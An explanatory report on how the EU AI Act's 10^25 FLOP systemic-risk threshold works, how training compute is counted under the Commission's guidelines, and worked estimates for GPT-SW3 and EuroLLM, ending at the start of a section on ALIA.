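# Training compute of European public language models and the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold

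## What does the 10^25 FLOP threshold do?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts have begun to apply in stages. Most of the Act covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that screens job applicants. Its fifth chapter covers the models that these products run on. If a developer uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable, and the developer takes on stricter duties.

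The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Large commercial developers are the most likely to cross that threshold, but European governments and the EU also pay for language models, in good part to serve languages that commercial models handle less well. Five such projects are GPT-SW3, EuroLLM, ALIA, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM. They are public in the sense that their developers rely mainly on public money or public supercomputers. How near each comes to 10^25 can be calculated, but that alone doesn't settle whether the stricter duties could apply to it, because the European Commission can also place a model in the stricter tier by individual decision.

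### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. The adjustable numbers inside the function are its parameters. A model may have one billion parameters or several hundred billion, and developers now commonly train on trillions of tokens.

Training sets the model's parameters. The developer's software feeds in text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts it in that direction. It repeats this across the whole data set. Developers call the long first stage, on general text, pretraining. They often follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter round on selected examples such as questions with good answers, and sometimes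 with continued pretraining, in which they train an existing model on another large body of new data.

All of this is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a fixed number of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The legal definition, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, is slightly wider and covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" that involves them. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It grows with the size of the model, because a larger model needs more operations for each token, and with the size of the data set, because a larger data set contains more tokens.

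The Act counts the total number of operations (FLOP) used in training, however long they take. This is easily confused with FLOPS or FLOP/s, which hardware makers use for speed in operations per second. No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. One chip running for an hour is a GPU-hour (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual type of AI chip), so 10^25 FLOP take about 6.9 million GPU-hours at this rate. That is about nine and a half months on a thousand such chips or 29 days on ten thousand, and the Act treats both runs as the same size.

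### The two tiers

Chapter V sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping until someone places them on the market.

That definition contains no number, but the European Commission gives one in its guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, training compute above 10^23 FLOP indicates a general-purpose model if the model can also generate language or turn text into images or video. That figure, a rule of thumb, is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold and roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large data set. The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions, and the guidelines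 are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 3(64)). The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As examples, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale.

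The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk tier. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission may designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The threshold helps in applying the capability test in paragraph 1(a). Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute, the total over all the stages that the law counts, is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

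The legal test is therefore capability, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP is evidence of it. Article 51 creates no presumption that a model below the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, so one that matched the best models in evaluations would still satisfy paragraph 1(a).

The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, explains why the Act uses compute. A model's full capabilities may become clear only after release, once people use it, but a developer can calculate compute, one of the "relevant approximations" for capability, before then. The legislators meant the threshold as an initial figure. The recital provides for adjustment as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated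 text of 27 July 2026.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the legal standard rises as those models improve. The 10^25 FLOP threshold, however, stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The longer it stays fixed, the more models will cross it without being close to the most advanced.

### Entering the upper tier

A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities, presumed or proven, must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. This expressly includes public authorities and agencies, so public ownership does not exempt a model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the two-week period starts when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. A provider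 who knows that a planned run will pass 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot wait for the run to finish before notifying. If the Commission discovers a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified it of, it may designate the model as having systemic risk.

With the notification, the provider may argue that the model should stay out of the tier. Under the narrow wording of Article 52(2), it has to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the condition. In its FAQ, the European Commission interprets this somewhat more generously and also allows providers to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities in the first place. That would be the natural argument for a model that took a lot of compute to train but turned out mediocre. The provider bears the burden of proof, and filing the arguments does not suspend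 its duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties count from when the model met the threshold.

*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

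The cybersecurity duty does not suit public projects well, because the infrastructure is typically a supercomputer that a separate centre runs for many users. Once a project has published its weights (the trained values of the parameters), there is also little left in the model to steal.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

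Open-source providers also lose two exemptions when a model enters the upper tier. In the lower tier, the European Commission's text of *Article 53* exempts them from two documentation duties if the licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and if they publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and usage. The Commission adds that the model must not be monetised. The text of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu similarly exempts open-source providers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it.

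| Duty | Lower tier, open-source | Lower tier, other models | Upper tier, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | no | yes | yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | no | yes | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | no | yes | yes |
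| Notification to the Commission | no | no | yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

An open-source project in the lower tier thus has two main tasks, the copyright policy and the training summary. The documentation required in the upper tier may add little extra work if the project publishes most of that material anyway. Ongoing adversarial testing and incident reporting would be harder to sustain, because they need staff for as long as the model is in use, and research grants last only for a limited time.

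### What applies in December 2026

All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The delay covers GPT-SW3, which was released well before the cut-off, but not Apertus, which was released in September 2025.

The European Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission says they include requesting information, requesting access to a model to evaluate it, requiring measures against risks, and having a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines, which the Commission's text of *Article 101* caps at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for any body with a turnover below €500 million, which would include many research institutes.

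The AI Office prefers to use informal "technical compliance dialogues" first, but it also sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Companies that build on a general-purpose model can now also complain to the Commission about the model's provider, through a channel set out in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026).

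The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began, through the so-called digital omnibus, but did not change the threshold. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postpones the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and leaves Articles 51 to 55 and the definitions in Article 3(63) to (65) unchanged. Within Chapter V it changes only Article 56(6), so the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act. The Commission must still assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result, and providers may still rely on codes it finds adequate. The omnibus also restates the Commission's power to amend the threshold. That power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also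 block an individual amendment.

### The five projects

GPT-SW3 is a family of models for Swedish and the other Nordic languages. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built it with the state research institute RISE and with support from the innovation agency Vinnova. The models were trained on Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University. A private foundation paid for the supercomputer, so calling the models "public" is slightly imprecise.

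A group of universities and companies, including Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the University of Edinburgh and the translation company Unbabel, developed EuroLLM with funding from EU research programmes. They trained it on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, one of the EuroHPC supercomputers that the EU and its member states jointly own.

ALIA is the Spanish government's programme for models in Spanish and the country's co-official languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center develops the models on the same MareNostrum 5, with money from the Spanish state and the EU's recovery fund.

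Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus with Swiss public money. They trained it on the centre's Alps machine in Lugano.

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium led by Charles University in Prague, with funding from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and computing time on EuroHPC machines. It aims to build a series of open models for all official EU languages and some others. Its partners include companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn, as well as AI Sweden, which made GPT-SW3, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which made ALIA.

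Apertus comes from Switzerland, which is not an EU member, and the Act applies to it only if its makers place it on the EU market. Article 2(1)(a), in the copy held by ETO Agora, an archive of AI legislation, covers providers who place general-purpose models on that market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU. The Commission counts a first release by download as placing a model on the market, and under Article 3(10) a free release can qualify as well as a paid one. However, Article 3(10) also refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and the wording does not make clear whether a university that gives a model away is engaged in one. The same doubt applies to public projects inside the EU.

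## How is training compute counted under the AI Act?

The AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but doesn't explain how to count training compute. Recital 111 says only that the cumulative amount includes activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers more specific questions, such as whether to count a failed test run or the earlier training of a model taken from another developer. The guidelines came out in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As of May 2026, their download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission,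 2025), listed no revised version.

The threshold may change sooner than the counting rules. The Commission's priorities for 2026 include reviewing it, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has also published six studies by outside experts on how to apply the Act to general-purpose models. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one captures too many older models. It is also the most detailed treatment of how to measure and check training compute under the Act, though the views in it are only those of its authors.

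### What goes into the total

Under the annex's general rule, a provider should count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular any compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The European Commission did not attempt a complete list because training techniques change too quickly. Some entries in this table therefore follow from the general rule rather than from explicit wording.

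| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | yes | recital 111 |
| Continued pretraining | yes | updates parameters |
| Fine-tuning | yes | recital 111 |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | updates parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including rejected samples | yes | recital 111 and annex |
| Earlier training of weights taken over from another model | yes | annex |
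| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no | annex |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | no | annex |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no | annex |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | no | annex |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | no | annex |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | no | annex |

Compute continues to count after a model is released. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as development of the same model, and it expects a provider below the threshold to keep monitoring compute for as long as the model is in use. Recital 111 mentions only enhancement "prior to deployment", which is compatible with the Commission's approach if each new version counts as a separate deployment.

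Reinforcement learning is a later training stage in which the model generates answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The compute used to adjust the parameters clearly counts. The compute used to generate the answers probably does too, since the answers are a kind of private synthetic data, but the compute used to train the second model does not.

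These later stages used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 1 per cent of the pretraining compute for Meta's Llama 3 405B, but that post-training took roughly 20 per cent of the budget for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The share may grow further. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play chess and compared ways of dividing a fixed compute budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent with larger budgets. Percentages from such a small model will not carry over to a large multilingual one, but they are a reason to treat any pretraining-only figure as a minimum.

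Synthetic data is text that a model has generated for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the other 90 to make the selection. None of it counts if the developer abandons the experiment and discards the results. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The exemption depends on whether the data is publicly accessible, not on who generated it, so a project that publishes its own synthetic data could apparently leave out the compute it used to generate it. Erben and colleagues would have excluded all reusable synthetic data, though they concede that recital 111 supports including it.

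A developer who merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, must count the compute behind those weights in the new model's total. In distillation, where a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of another, the compute used to train the parent model does not count. If the parent took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a project that starts from its weights is already above the threshold. A project that only imitates its outputs counts its own training compute and, if it keeps those outputs private, the compute used to generate them.

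Erben and colleagues propose counting only the largest component when a new model is assembled from existing ones, which is more lenient than the Commission's rule. A model combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP under their rule and 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's.

Under the European Commission's indicative threshold, a developer who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the developer cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. If the original has systemic risk, a modified model above the threshold is presumed to have it too.

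### Counting from parameters and tokens

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the annex describes two. The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model and the amount of training data. For most large language models it reduces to

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, in which the model calculates its prediction, the software multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the product to a sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, it uses two more to calculate how the prediction error would change with the parameter, and another two to pass the error signal back to the preceding layer. If a developer freezes some parameters, so that they no longer change, the software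 can skip calculating how the error would change with them, and the count for those parameters falls from six operations to four.

Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

D, the number of training tokens, includes repetitions. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission counts this as about 10 trillion tokens.

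The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the earlier tokens in the same input. This computation grows with the length of the input as well as the size of the model. Erben and colleagues measured the effect of the omission on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of the training on inputs of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation. They consider the simple formula good enough unless a developer trains mainly on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more.

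The Commission's test for when attention is negligible seems to contain a mistake. According to a footnote in the annex, the number of parameters should be significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, that is about 11,000 parameters, and every modern language model has vastly more. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the annex cites for the formula, compares that figure with the model's width instead, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The width is typically a few thousand, so by that test attention is not negligible for an input this long.

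Mixture-of-experts models need a different value for P because they use only a few of their blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token. The Commission limits the simple formula to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If a mixture-of-experts model has 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion per token, entering the full count would overstate its compute tenfold. Erben and colleagues recommend entering only the active parameters. This fits the Commission's more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

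### Counting from chips and hours

The hardware-based method starts from the machine:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second and U the utilisation. Suppose that the developer of the invented model used 4,000 chips for 70 days, or 6.048 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the run achieved 40 per cent of it:

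4,000 × (6.048 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 8 per cent more than the first method gave, and attention alone could explain most of the difference. Developers often publish GPU-hours instead of N and L. The total here is 6.72 million GPU-hours, and the calculation is the same once the hours are converted to seconds.

Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for training language models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports values from below 1 to around 90 per cent across all kinds of AI workloads, and distinguishes between two ways of measuring utilisation. If the invented run's utilisation were unknown, its GPU-hours could correspond to 4.8 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which fall on either side of the threshold.

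The two measures of utilisation differ because chips often do the same work twice. To save memory, training software may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer who reports a run of 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The Commission's rules exclude recomputation, so the lower figure is correct. If utilisation in such a run was 60 per cent with recomputation included, the provider should enter 40 per cent for U.

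The peak speed must also match the number format used in the training run. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations the same at any precision. Using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run therefore gives about half the true figure.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models with enough published data and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed that providers report both results and use the geometric mean, which for the invented model is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission did not adopt this proposal, and providers need to use only one method.

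The two results are also often not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are correct. Developers commonly calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second and the operations that the architecture requires per token. The hardware estimate then uses the same operations-per-token figure as the architecture estimate, so a wrong parameter count would distort both.

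### Near the threshold

Both figures for the invented model cover pretraining only. Suppose the developer then generates 2 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with another model of the same size, keeps half a trillion, and uses these in a continued pretraining run of 1 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token because it needs only the forward pass. Reinforcement learning takes eight if the developer trains on every generated token, two for generating it and six for training on it.

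| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.00 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data, 2 trillion tokens generated | 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 0.40 × 10^24 |
| Continued pretraining, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.60 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning, 50 billion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^10 | 0.03 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, 300 billion tokens | 8 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 | 0.24 × 10^24 |
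| Total | | 10.27 × 10^24 |

The total, 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, is just above the threshold. Only pretraining comes near the threshold on its own, and the later stages make up about 12 per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues suggested that providers need not track minor operations in detail if these make up less than 20 per cent of the total. Under that approach, the developer might have stopped counting at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission's annex contains no such allowance.

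An estimate is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. If a provider reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

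The 30 per cent margin sets how accurate the estimate must be and does not change the threshold. The developer of the invented model cannot subtract 30 per cent from its 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid notifying the European Commission. The Commission expects providers to estimate the cumulative total before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, the notification must state the amount to two significant figures and explain the method.

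It is less clear what happens if a provider estimates 9.0 × 10^24 in good faith but turns out to have used more than 10^25. Article 51(2) refers to the compute used, not the estimate, so the presumption would probably apply. A provider just below the threshold therefore has good reason to contact the AI Office early, particularly as the Commission may require notification once crossing it is "reasonably likely". The choice of method can also matter, because with the average 1.4-fold gap, the lower result is about 29 per cent below the higher one, which is almost the whole margin.

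None of this changes the result for models far from the threshold. A model estimated at a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold would stay below it even if the true figure were five times the estimate.

### The lower line at 10^23

The indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models uses a narrower count. It includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so it excludes compute used to generate synthetic data.

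The 10^23 FLOP figure builds on recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The European Commission converted this into compute using eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose values ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the simple formula, a dense model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, one with seven billion after 2.4 trillion, and one with 70 billion after 240 billion.

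*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission originally proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because several of its earlier examples were research models from academic groups and non-profit organisations, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This reason does not exempt universities.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is one exception, because it can do just one kind of task. The indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP still covers many models. In July 2025, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

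### Checking a declared figure

According to Erben and colleagues, a regulator faces two separate difficulties, because a provider may report too little compute or may not report a training run at all.

For declared runs, the easiest check is to compare the two estimates with each other and with the energy used. The study treats a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. This catches mistakes and careless understatement, but a provider that invents consistent figures would pass, because all the inputs come from the provider. Cloud companies could supply independent data, since they record their customers' use for billing. However, about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, the Commission's legal power to demand such records is uncertain, and the records are less useful as a check if the cloud company and the model developer are affiliated.

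Erben and colleagues discuss finding undeclared training runs through a register of large computing clusters, identity checks on cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could also look more closely at any model that scores far better on tests than its declared compute would suggest, but a high score would not prove under-reporting, because better data or methods may explain it. Tamper-resistant logging on chips would provide stronger evidence, but the technology was not ready when Erben and colleagues wrote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that existing rules include no independent technical way to confirm that reported training compute is accurate.

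For now, the Commission relies mainly on documents and its power to request information. Providers must include training compute, training time and energy use in their technical documentation, but lower-tier open-source providers don't have to prepare any. For most public models, the available evidence is therefore the supercomputing centres' records and whatever the developers choose to publish. The records are an outside check for EuroLLM, but they are less independent for ALIA and Apertus because those models' computing centres also helped develop them.

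## How much compute went into GPT-SW3, EuroLLM and ALIA?

ALIA-40B, the largest Spanish model, took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a quarter of the threshold. The largest EuroLLM model took about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6 per cent of the threshold, and the largest GPT-SW3 model took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than 1 per cent. The developers of all three have published parameter and token counts, so anyone can repeat these estimates with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, which suits dense models like these.

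The simple count has two small errors, which partly offset each other. It includes the input embeddings, a table of starting values for each token, although looking up a value takes no multiplication. It also omits most of attention, which adds roughly 6 × layers × width × input length operations per token. For EuroLLM-9B, which has 42 layers, a width of 4,096 and inputs of 4,096 tokens, leaving out the embeddings lowers the total by 6 per cent and adding attention raises it by 8 per cent. For all the models below, a more detailed count is within about 5 per cent of the simple one.

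### GPT-SW3

Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-SW3*, describe six models with between 126 million and 40 billion parameters. Their data set holds around 320 billion tokens of Nordic-language text, English and program code, but they went on training beyond that amount, up to 372.2 billion tokens. For the largest model this gives

6 × (4.0 × 10^10) × (3.722 × 10^11) ≈ 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

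Using the size of the data set instead would give 7.7 × 10^22, which is 14 per cent too low. The model's dimensions (48 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens) imply about 39.2 billion parameters, 2 per cent fewer than the rounded count used here. Attention adds about 2 per cent to the compute, which roughly offsets the difference.

The hardware figures fit this estimate. Ekgren and colleagues trained the 40-billion model on 160 Nvidia A100 chips and measured a combined speed of 1.96 × 10^16 FLOP per second, 39 per cent of peak. At that rate the run would take 53 days, or about 200,000 GPU-hours. The two methods are not independent, so the paper's total for all training runs, 560,000 GPU-hours, is a better test. The same calculation for all six model sizes, using the measured speed of each, gives about 410,000. Ekgren and colleagues call their total very rough and probably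 too high. Some of the difference must also be repeated work, since they found an error in the data preparation during the first runs of the small models. Even if all 560,000 hours had gone into the largest model, it would have used 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.5 per cent of the threshold.

Fine-tuning added little compute. The team made instruction-following versions of four models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, and used at most 680 million tokens for each. For the 20-billion-parameter model, this adds 0.2 per cent to the training compute.

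The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The 40-billion-parameter GPT-SW3 model falls 11 per cent short of that figure. If the Commission follows its guidelines, none of the duties in Chapter V can apply to GPT-SW3.

That conclusion is open to doubt. GPT-SW3 falls short of 10^23 FLOP by less than the 30 per cent error that the Commission tolerates, and that threshold is indicative and allows exceptions. The model also has 40 billion parameters, forty times the number mentioned in recital 98. Its developers tested it on tasks ranging from reading comprehension to science questions, so it is hard to claim that it can do only one thing. Continued pretraining on only another 45 billion tokens would bring it to 10^23 FLOP.

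AI Sweden has since gained access to far more computing time. With the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, it secured 8.8 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 for 2024 and 2025, according to AI Sweden's *EuroLingua-GPT*. The machine's Nvidia H100 chips have a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format commonly used for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the allocation would provide about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. However, the allocation caps the total compute for everything the project runs, including experiments and models of several sizes, while the Act counts each model's compute separately.

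### EuroLLM

EuroLLM-9B has 9.153 billion parameters. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *EuroLLM-9B*, divide its pretraining into phases of 3.6 trillion, 400 billion and 40 billion tokens, with better data in each successive phase. The total is 4.04 trillion tokens:

6 × (9.153 × 10^9) × (4.04 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

For the larger model, Ramos, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *EuroLLM-22B*, give 22.639 billion parameters and approximately 4 trillion tokens. utter-project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B*, which the developers published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is more precise about the last phase and puts it at 100 billion tokens. With the same first two phases as in the 9B model, this makes 4.1 trillion:

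6 × (2.2639 × 10^10) × (4.1 × 10^12) ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Rounding the token count to 4 trillion would give 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The model card lists 56 layers and the technical report lists 54, but this doesn't affect the estimate. The 56 is probably a misprint, since only 54 layers fit the published total of 22.639 billion parameters.

Post-training compute is harder to estimate because the developers give the number of examples but not their length. Ramos and colleagues fine-tuned the 22B model on 10.6 million examples, with five passes over the data. At an assumed average of 1,000 tokens per example, that is 53 billion tokens and 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.3 per cent of pretraining compute. An average of 3,000 tokens would raise the share to just under 4 per cent. The first version of EuroLLM-9B was fine-tuned on only 1.95 million examples. If they also averaged 1,000 tokens and were used five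 times, post-training added about 0.25 per cent to its pretraining compute.

These shares are low because the developers relied only on supervised fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They also removed step-by-step reasoning from the fine-tuning examples that contained it.

Synthetic data is harder to account for. The last pretraining phase of both models includes 1.7 million synthetic mathematics samples and educational texts the team translated into eight languages with Tower, its own family of translation models. The amount of translated text is unknown, but the size of the last phase sets a rough limit. If the largest Tower model, which has 70 billion parameters, had generated all 100 billion tokens in the last phase of the 22B model, it would have used 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.5 per cent of pretraining.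 Discarded samples could add to this. The fine-tuning data probably falls under the exemption for public synthetic data, since the team has published it.

*EuroLLM-9B-2512*, utter-project's update of the smaller model, adds the 22B model's long-context phase, which trains it to handle inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. A new instruction-following version uses the 22B model's fine-tuning recipe. Both add to the original 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the extra phase again used 100 billion tokens, the new total is about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

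A full hardware check isn't possible for EuroLLM, because the developers trained both models on 400 H100 chips but have not published how long either run took. The best substitute is the size of the computing grant. *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe* (2025), a EuroHPC conference slide deck by André Martins, one of the project's leaders, gives it as 1.68 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 for all three planned models, with 1.7, 9 and 22 billion parameters. If the smallest model was also trained on about 4 trillion tokens, pretraining all three took 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 570,000 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation.

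That is only a third of the grant. Lower utilisation, experiments, post-training and repeated work after hardware failures, which Martins mentions as a cause of delays, could each explain part of the gap. Some of the hours may also have gone to other work. The grant is more useful as an upper limit. If the team had spent all of it on a single model at 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the typical range, training would have used 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge two further EuroHPC grants without giving their size, so the true limit could be higher.

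EuroLLM's website still lists the 22B model as the project's flagship, and the models in preview are smaller. One adds image input to EuroLLM-9B, so its total training compute is at least the 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP used for that model. Another is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.6 billion parameters, of which 600 million are active for each token. Training it on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, even less than GPT-SW3. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* reports that the project has a new grant of 2 million GPU-hours on the JUPITER supercomputer, so a larger model may follow.

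### ALIA

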